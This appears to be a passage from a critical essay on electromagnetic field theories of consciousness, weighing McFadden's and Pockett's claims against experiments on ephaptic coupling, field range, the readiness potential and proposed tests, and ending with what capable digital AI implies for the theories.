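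Durand, in *Neural WiFi*, reports a stronger effect in slices of mouse hippocampus. Slow waves kept travelling after the team blocked both the synapses and the direct electrical junctions between cells, and they crossed a complete cut if the gap was no wider than 400 micrometres. Durand concludes that each group of neurons can make the next group fire through its field. In *Theta waves, neural spikes and seizures can propagate by ephaptic coupling*, Subramanian, Chiang and colleagues (2022) used a drug to provoke epileptic activity in living, anaesthetised rats, then cut through the hippocampus. In these four animals, 70% of seizures crossed the cut, as did 54% of the brief discharges between seizures. Insulation placed in the cut stopped both.

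These experiments leave little doubt that the brain's own fields can influence neurons. But they mostly used activity in which large numbers of neurons fire together, such as the rhythm of deep sleep or a seizure, and consciousness is typically faint or absent in those states. McFadden replies that such widespread synchrony contains hardly any information about the outside world. This may explain why those fields are not conscious, but it does not show whether the weaker and more varied fields of a waking brain can also influence neurons.

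The objection is strongest for gamma waves. McFadden cites studies that link gamma synchrony with conscious hearing and with switches between competing images. Yet Anastassiou and colleagues found that a field oscillating at 30 cycles per second needed a strength of 5.6 mV/mm to affect the timing of neurons' pulses, about eleven times the natural strength of gamma waves. At one cycle per second, 0.74 mV/mm was enough. The comparison with natural gamma waves is rough, because the natural figure comes from the hippocampus and a working network might amplify the effect. *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction* found that artificially induced waves of up to 50 cycles per second could cross a cut in hippocampal slices, but they were too weak to make neurons fire.

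The cerebellum, which helps to control movement, provides a natural example of ephaptic coupling. *Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons* models a well-studied contact there, where the electric discharge from one cell's fibre immediately affects the neighbouring cell. Pockett and many others regard the cerebellum as unconscious, so a field that influences neurons is evidently not enough for consciousness. McFadden could answer that this influence never reaches speech or memory.

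### From timing to behaviour

Recent modelling is still about timing. Jæger and Tveito (2026), in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, simulated two pyramidal neurons a micrometre apart and found that each could alter when the other fired. *The goo that binds us*, which argues for a field theory, puts the shift at one to three milliseconds for fields of 1 to 5 mV/mm. Such a shift could matter because a neuron is more likely to fire when pulses from several others arrive together. But changes in timing alone would not be enough for McFadden's theory, in which the field passes specific information to neurons and can determine whether a person acts.

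Hunt and MacIver believe that research on memory has already shown fields to have this kind of effect. They cite an analysis of recordings from a memory task, which found evidence that fields help to coordinate the brain areas storing a memory. But the researchers inferred this influence with mathematical models and machine learning, and did not alter the field to see whether memory changed.

Stimulation from outside the head provides more direct evidence about behaviour. Hunt and MacIver report that weak currents through the scalp, producing fields of 0.4 to 0.8 mV/mm in the brain, can change behaviour and cognition. The brain's own fields are at least as strong in places, so they might do the same. However, an applied field runs in one direction across a large region, while the brain's own field varies over fractions of a millimetre.

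McFadden also appeals to TMS, whose fields he says are similar in magnitude to the brain's own, but they are far stronger. To make neurons fire, a TMS pulse typically induces a field of around 100 mV/mm, at least 25 times as strong as the field of ordinary theta waves. The resulting disturbances of sight and movement show that neurons respond to strong fields, which nobody disputes.

### Can the field reach far enough?

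Pockett accepts that the field affects nearby neurons, so her objection to McFadden concerns distance. The aligned cells of the cortex act as dipoles, pairs of positive and negative charge a short way apart. A dipole's field falls with the cube of distance, so at twice the distance it is an eighth as strong. Pockett therefore thinks conscious patterns fade within a few millimetres. Neurons in the spinal cord drive the muscles, and areas at the rear of the frontal lobe drive those neurons, but nearly all the patterns that might be conscious are too far away to affect either. The possible exception is the pattern in the area for touch, which is next to the motor cortex, but Pockett thinks it has the wrong orientation.

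The measurements of Rebollo and colleagues support Pockett. A response of about 530 microvolts on one side of the cut had shrunk to 6.7 microvolts at a distance of 1.5 millimetres, and across their recording sites the voltage fell almost exactly with the inverse square of distance. The field is the slope of the voltage, which under that rule is 2*V*/*r* at distance *r*, where *V* is the voltage there. At 1.5 millimetres the field was therefore about 0.009 mV/mm, some 80 times weaker than the weakest field that affected the timing of single neurons in the rat slices.

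McFadden replied in 2002 that a distorted signal can still carry information, as long as firing in one place consistently changes the chance of firing in another. He is right about distortion, but a signal can also become too faint to have any effect. McFadden therefore relies on his relay of synchronous neurons to keep the signal strong.

Durand's waves show that a relay can work through fields alone, without synapses, but it is slow. Hunt and MacIver cite a calculation that ephaptic effects might travel up to 5,000 times faster than synaptic ones, because the field itself spreads almost instantly. In a relay, however, each group of neurons has to fire before it can excite the next, and the waves in the hippocampus travel at about 0.1 metres per second. At that speed, a signal would take a second to cross ten centimetres of brain. It would cover one centimetre in the 100 milliseconds or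 so that a stimulus takes to produce the returning activity that Pockett associates with experience.

For longer distances, McFadden describes loops of connected neurons and, between the two halves of the brain, the corpus callosum. Signals there travel along fibres and cross synapses, so this relay is ordinary neural signalling. McFadden can still say that a local field affects neurons in each area along the way, including the areas that start speech and movement. That would answer Pockett's objection, because such a field is close enough to the neurons it has to influence. But the field that tips a driver towards braking would then be a different field from the one in the visual cortex that encodes the child in the road.

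### The readiness potential

Pockett's other reason for denying that conscious fields start movements is timing. Libet asked people to move whenever they felt like it and to report when they had first intended to. Their EEG showed a slow build-up of activity called the readiness potential, which began before the reported intention. Pockett puts the gap at about 350 milliseconds, and McFadden at up to 500.

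Pockett and a colleague later found that the gap disappears when people move because of a specific decision instead of a spontaneous urge. That again seemed to allow for conscious decisions to cause movements. But other researchers found that events after a movement can change when people say they intended it. People misled into thinking they had moved later than they did also reported a later intention. Pockett concludes that people don't experience the start of a movement and only infer afterwards that they must have willed it.

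McFadden reads the build-up as the early part of a single process. At first only a few neurons take part, and their field is too weak to affect firing. As more neurons fire in synchrony, the field grows until it can reinforce the movement or veto it, and at that point the person becomes aware of the intention. He compares the field's role to the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, which had causes of its own but still helped to cause the First World War.

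McFadden is right that earlier brain activity doesn't rule out a later conscious cause. Pockett's evidence about misleading reports also weakens the case against one, since if people cannot say accurately when they formed an intention, their reports cannot prove that it came too late. But the recordings would look the same if the field grew in this way and had no effect on the movement. To support McFadden's version, someone would have to show that the field becomes strong enough to affect the relevant neurons at about the time of awareness, and a scalp EEG is too blurred for that.

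### Phones and scanners

One objection to McFadden's theory is that if thoughts are electromagnetic fields, a mobile phone or an MRI scanner should disturb them. McFadden answers that slowly changing external electric fields hardly penetrate the head. The waves from a phone do penetrate, fading to about a third of their strength after a centimetre, but they oscillate millions or billions of times per second, far too fast to interact with brain rhythms. This is a good answer, because a neuron's voltage cannot follow a field that reverses so quickly.

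MRI scanners are a better test. McFadden says evolution has tuned the brain to its own signals, so a scanner's field is incoherent to the brain and could perhaps disrupt a thought but not form one. That would not explain why people think normally during a scan. A simpler explanation is that the scanner's main magnetic field is steady and induces no current in someone lying still. The fields that the scanner switches on and off to build the image do induce currents, but these are brief pulses, and neurons respond much more readily to slow changes than to fast ones.

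Pockett predicts that an outside field will leave experience unchanged unless its spatial pattern matches the brain's. Otherwise the conscious pattern rides on top of it, "like a boat on an ocean". This comparison fits a voltage that is the same everywhere, which neurons cannot detect, but not a uniform field, in which the voltage changes steadily from one end of a neuron to the other. Experimenters often place brain slices between two parallel wires, and the nearly uniform fields this creates shift the voltage of neurons. So even on Pockett's theory, a strong enough field without any pattern could affect experience by changing the neural activity that produces the conscious pattern.

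### One field or two?

McFadden's explanation of split-brain patients requires the field to have a short range, because otherwise cutting the connection between the brain's halves would not divide the field. But he needs a long range to explain why people can whistle while riding a bicycle but cannot read and hold a conversation at the same time. According to McFadden, unconscious tasks can use separate sets of neurons, but "there is only ever one EM field in the brain", so conscious thoughts interfere like the ripples from two stones thrown into a pond.

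Electromagnetic fields interfere only where they overlap. If the brain's field fades within millimetres, two thoughts in distant parts of the cortex will hardly disturb each other. But if it stays strong across the whole brain, cutting the bundle of fibres that connects the hemispheres should not give a patient two consciousnesses.

The brain has one global field in the sense that an electrode on the scalp can detect activity from centimetres away. But by McFadden's definition, only the part of the field that influences neurons is conscious, and its direct influence is local. He might say that fibres keep distant local fields in step, and that all the fields in step form one consciousness. This would fit the patients, but neurons would again do much of the unifying. The visual and auditory areas are centimetres apart, so the sight and sound of a bell would belong to one experience because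 neurons in those areas exchange signals, as someone who attributes consciousness to neurons would also say.

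## Can an experiment show that consciousness is a field?

The brain's EM field changes with the activity of its neurons, so an experience that correlates with a certain field also correlates with the neural activity that produces it. A critic can therefore accept every correlation McFadden and Pockett cite and still attribute consciousness to neurons. If no possible observation could distinguish the two views, field theories would be untestable.

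Pockett made a similar complaint about her opponents in 2017. Experiments can show whether a neural process is necessary or sufficient for consciousness, she wrote, but it is unclear what experiment could falsify the claim that the process *is* consciousness. The complaint applies equally to the claim that a field pattern is consciousness. Field theorists therefore need cases in which the field changes but the activity of the neurons does not, or the reverse.

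The visual cortex seems to offer such an experiment. When each eye is shown a different picture, people see the two pictures in turn instead of a blend. Researchers trained monkeys to report which picture they were seeing. According to Pockett, 60% to 80% of the cells in several visual areas kept responding to their preferred picture even when the monkey was seeing the other one. McFadden describes a related experiment in which monkeys pulled a lever when a red dot disappeared. Firing in the first two visual areas did not follow what the monkeys perceived, but changes in the local field potential at 9 to 30 cycles per second did. Pockett (2022), in *Midwifing a Science of Consciousness*, concludes from findings of this kind that the view that consciousness is brain activity has failed.

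The findings are evidence only against the narrower view that consciousness is neuronal firing. Someone who identifies consciousness with neural activity more broadly can count the synaptic input that produces local field potentials as part of that activity. Firing also matches perception in parts of the temporal lobe, where about 90% of cells fired only when the monkey saw their preferred picture.

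### Köhler's currents

A field theory can fail a test, as Köhler's did. *Consciousness and Neural Force Fields* (Lindahl and Århem, 2016) describes an experiment in which Köhler and Hans Wallach asked people to stare at a cross while a shape appeared to one side of it. They then removed the shape and showed two others, one on each side of the cross. The one near the first shape's position looked smaller, paler and further away than the other.

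Köhler proposed that each shape a person sees sets up an electric current in the visual cortex. He thought a lasting current made the tissue around it more resistant, which diverted the next shape's current and distorted how that shape looked. If he was right, anything that changed how well the cortex conducts electricity should also distort vision.

Lashley's gold strips and pins should have done this, but his monkeys saw as well as before. In 1955 Roger Sperry and colleagues tried harsher versions in cats. They made many fine cuts through the visual cortex and embedded tantalum wires, which conduct electricity. In other cats they inserted mica plates, which block it. The cats could still largely tell similar shapes apart.

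Pockett agrees that these experiments disproved Köhler's theory, but she replies that his currents were hypothetical, whereas her fields are local field potentials, which any well-equipped laboratory can record. Her fields therefore exist, but the experiments could still count against her theory. She suggests that different experiences within one sense correspond to patterns that vary along the cortex over 1 to 3 millimetres. Wires scattered through the visual cortex may well disturb patterns of that size, and if they did, the cats' experience should have changed. Perhaps it did and the tests missed it, because a cat could learn to choose the right shape even if both looked odd. Someone would have to measure the field around such implants to find out whether the results count against Pockett.

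### Pockett's layers

Pockett's 2012 hypothesis about the shape of conscious fields was also specific enough for an experiment to disprove. She derived each layer of the field from anatomy. The negative layer lies near the surface of the cortex, where returning signals reach the pyramidal cells. The two positive layers surround the cell bodies, which lie in two bands, one above layer 4 of the cortex and one below it. Layer 4 contains almost no pyramidal cell bodies, so it should stay neutral. The motor areas lack layer 4, so their fields should have no neutral gap.

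If the gap is necessary for consciousness, the motor areas, the cerebellum, the hippocampus and everything beneath the cortex cannot produce experience. As evidence about the motor areas, Pockett cites a study by Desmurget and colleagues of patients awake during brain surgery. When the team stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, patients felt a desire to move. With stronger stimulation, they believed they had moved, although their muscles showed no activity. When the team stimulated the premotor region, patients moved but firmly denied it.

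These results are striking, but they only weakly support the neutral layer. Pockett chose the layer because she already believed that people do not experience the start of a movement, so further evidence for that belief cannot independently confirm her choice. The results also fit the view that motor areas lack the right circuits.

Her hypothesis makes a riskier prediction about other species, that no animal without a six-layered cortex can be conscious. Birds lack such a cortex, but Lindahl and Århem note that the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman thought some birds probably have a basic form of consciousness. This is hard to settle because birds can't describe their experience.

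A more direct test is to measure the field at different depths. The neuroscientists Kajikawa and Schroeder did this in the auditory cortex of awake monkeys, and in 2017 Pockett compared their recordings with her prediction. The first signals to arrive produced a very small potential in layer 4, which spread no more than a couple of hundred micrometres, as she expected. The later and much larger potential did not have the shape she predicted. Its negative part extended much further down, and its positive part was almost entirely in layers 5 and 6. There was no upper positive band, and so no neutral gap between two positive bands.

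Pockett said that her idea "may be partly right", which is generous, because the small first potential follows from ordinary anatomy and the recordings lacked the feature that was supposed to mark a conscious field. If the monkeys heard the sounds, that feature is not necessary for consciousness. Her broader theory survives because she claims only that some pattern is conscious, and she can propose another. But a theory is hard to refute if its proponent can always replace one pattern with another. Her prediction for the motor areas was still untested in 2017, when she suggested recording at several depths there during the readiness potential.

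### Cancelling the sound of a click

Pockett has also designed an experiment to remove the field while leaving the synapses at work. She proposes doing it in epilepsy patients who already have electrodes in their brains to help surgeons find the source of their seizures. It would go as follows:

1. Play a click, confirm that the patient always hears it, and record the local field potential it produces at the spot where the theory locates the experience.
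2. Play the click again while a computer monitors the voltage at that spot and injects just enough current to hold it steady. The current replaces the positive charge that the fluid loses when ions enter the cells.
3. Compare the injected current with the original local field potential. If the synapses are working normally, the current should be an upside-down copy of it. Too much current would stop the synapses, and too little would leave some of the field in place.
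4. Ask the patient whether they heard the click.

If patients reliably stopped hearing the click, Pockett would conclude that the field pattern was the sound. She thinks doctors might then treat chronic pain by cancelling its field, much as some headphones cancel noise.

If a patient still heard the click, that would not clearly refute Pockett's theory. One electrode controls only the tissue right around it, so the rest of the pattern would remain. She expects that disrupting part of the pattern would be enough to disrupt the experience, but she could drop that assumption and keep the theory.

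If the patient stopped hearing the sound, that would not prove Pockett right either, because holding the voltage outside a neuron steady also affects the voltage across its membrane. The channels that make a neuron fire respond to that voltage, although Pockett points out that most of the channels opened by chemical signals at synapses do not. Her check on the current could show that the neurons received their usual input, but not that they fired as usual.

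Recording the neurons' firing as well would help, but it cannot remove the problem entirely. A patient says "no" by moving muscles, which neurons control. If cancelling the field left every neuron firing exactly as before, the patient would still say "yes", whatever they had experienced. A changed answer therefore means neural activity changed somewhere, and a critic can attribute the lost experience to that change.

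Pockett cannot avoid this, since she accepts that the field must act on neurons for anyone to report an experience. McFadden's theory also allows for the patient to stop hearing the click, so the experiment would not decide between the two theories. It could still show that people need the field to hear or report a sound, which would be a major discovery.

By 2017 Pockett had repeatedly tried and failed to find somewhere to run the experiment. In 2022 she wrote that funding was impossible to get because the referees all believed that consciousness is a process and not a thing. In *What are Conscious Sensations?* (2023), she urged researchers to stop studying the question altogether, because others would probably put the results to dystopian uses.

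### Cutting a piece of cortex free

In 1994 Libet proposed a surgical test to separate the field's effects from those of nerve signals. Surgeons would cut every nerve connection to a small slab of cortex but preserve its blood supply, in a patient already due to have that tissue removed. They would then stimulate the slab. If the patient reported an experience, Libet would conclude that the mental field he had proposed had carried it across the cut.

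Barrett objects that Libet, Pockett and McFadden all expect that a patient could report an experience from cortex whose outgoing connections are cut. He considers this incompatible with physics, because neurons and synapses generate the field, and isolating them changes both the field and the experience. Barrett is right that no surgeon could cut the connections and leave the field unchanged. Libet's plan to stimulate the isolated slab only partly answers this, since it would restore activity but not necessarily the original pattern.

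The objection applies better to Libet's theory than to the current versions of McFadden's and Pockett's. McFadden explains split-brain patients by saying that cutting fibres isolates conscious information, so he should expect no report from a slab far from the speech areas. Pockett relies on ordinary nerve signals to carry a report, so on her theory an isolated slab could produce an experience that the patient could not report.

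Even if a patient did report something, the field might only have stimulated neurons on the other side of the cut. Those neurons could then produce both the experience and the report in the usual way. Seizures have crossed such a cut in living rats.

### Synchrony and shaped fields

McFadden predicts that awareness depends on whether neurons fire in step, not on how fast they fire. In 2020 he cited evidence that synchrony between the front and back of the cortex matches the level of consciousness in patients with brain injuries. Other theories can also explain a link with synchrony, since a neuron is more likely to fire when its inputs arrive together. McFadden replies that synchrony would help unconscious processing just as much. That is a reasonable point, but researchers had linked synchrony with perception before he published his theory, so the theory explains the link but did not predict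 it.

The measurements can also be misleading. Pockett describes a widely cited report that distant brain areas synchronise when people perceive a face. Other researchers could later repeat the result only with a reference electrode on the nose, which picked up tiny eye movements. She still thinks long-distance synchrony is necessary for conscious perception, though not sufficient.

McFadden also predicts that external fields of the right shape could alter specific responses. When someone decides how to respond to a stimulus, their EEG typically shows a wave called the P300. He expects radio or microwave fields of this kind to strengthen or suppress the movement that normally accompanies the P300, depending on the fields' frequency and timing. This conflicts with his reply to the objection about mobile phones, that such fields oscillate too fast to interact with brain rhythms. Slower fields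 would make a better test. If they altered responses as predicted, the result would support McFadden's claim that neurons can take up specific information from a field, but it would not show that the information was conscious.

### Two computers and a chip

Engineers can separate a machine's electromagnetic field from its circuits more easily than surgeons can separate a brain's. In 2002 McFadden imagined two computers, X, which generates a complex field, and Y, which takes up information from that field and uses it in its computing. He predicted that only Y would be conscious. If digital circuitry were enough for consciousness, X could be conscious too. Pockett would instead ask where the right field pattern was.

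McFadden's 2023 definition of consciousness makes his prediction less clear. The definition requires information to act on the system that generated it, but X's field acts on Y. By that definition, Y would not be conscious unless it also generated a field that affected its own computing.

McFadden argues that a machine can compute with a field, and cites as evidence a University of Sussex chip that learned to tell two tones apart. His accounts of the chip differ. In 2002 he said that cells that weren't wired to the others probably influenced them through electromagnetic coupling inside the chip. In 2020 he said that the chip worked best at night, when the researchers had the radio on, and that it had come to use coupling with the radio. Only the earlier account resembles his theory of the brain, in which neurons respond to a field they produce themselves.

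Adrian Thompson, who evolved the chip, suggested in 1996 that the unwired cells affected their immediate neighbours through either electromagnetic coupling or the power-supply wiring. The radio may come from a different experiment, in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved a circuit that picked up signals from nearby computers. Thompson's chip is therefore a possible but unproven example of computing with a field.

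### Digital computers

In 2002 McFadden wrote that the emergence of consciousness in a digital AI "will clearly disprove the cemi field theory". In 2020 he repeated that no conventional computer would ever be conscious, however fast or complex, and expected advances in computing to test this within about a decade.

He did not address how anyone would detect consciousness in a computer. Researchers rely on people's reports to detect it in humans, and McFadden defines conscious information in the brain as the information that matches such reports. But computers can produce reports too. Pockett points out that a novice could program a computer to type "I feel hot" whenever a thermostat registered a high temperature, and few people would believe it. She uses this example against theories that attribute consciousness to information processing, which she calls untestable. Under her own theory,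 the right field would be conscious in any hardware, so her theory has the same difficulty. A field theorist's best hope is to establish the theory in people first and then extend it to machines.

Intelligence is easier to detect than consciousness, and in 2020 McFadden linked the two. He argued that solving general problems, including planning, multi-step calculation, understanding language and creativity, requires the binding that consciousness provides. He borrowed a test question from the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who asked how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes. McFadden wrote that a child grasps the problem at once, but AI could not solve it. He said his theory explained why computers showed no sign of general intelligence.

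Computers now have these abilities. AI models running on conventional digital chips can answer the bicycle question, hold long conversations, carry out multi-step plans and solve research problems in mathematics that experts had failed to solve. Engineers design the chips so that their stray fields do not interfere with the computing.

McFadden therefore has to drop a claim, and the easier one to drop is that general problem-solving needs conscious binding. He could say that brains use consciousness for tasks that computers do in another way, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. If he said instead that these models have conscious binding without a field that affects their computing, he would be abandoning his theory.

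The theory would survive this change but lose some of its support. McFadden argues that natural selection favoured conscious fields because processing information in a field gave our ancestors an advantage. Since digital circuits can solve such problems without using a field, he would need to show what the field adds in a brain, such as greater speed or lower energy use. He could no longer treat a computer's failure at a task as a sign that it lacks consciousness, and critics could no longer treat its success as a refutation of the theory.
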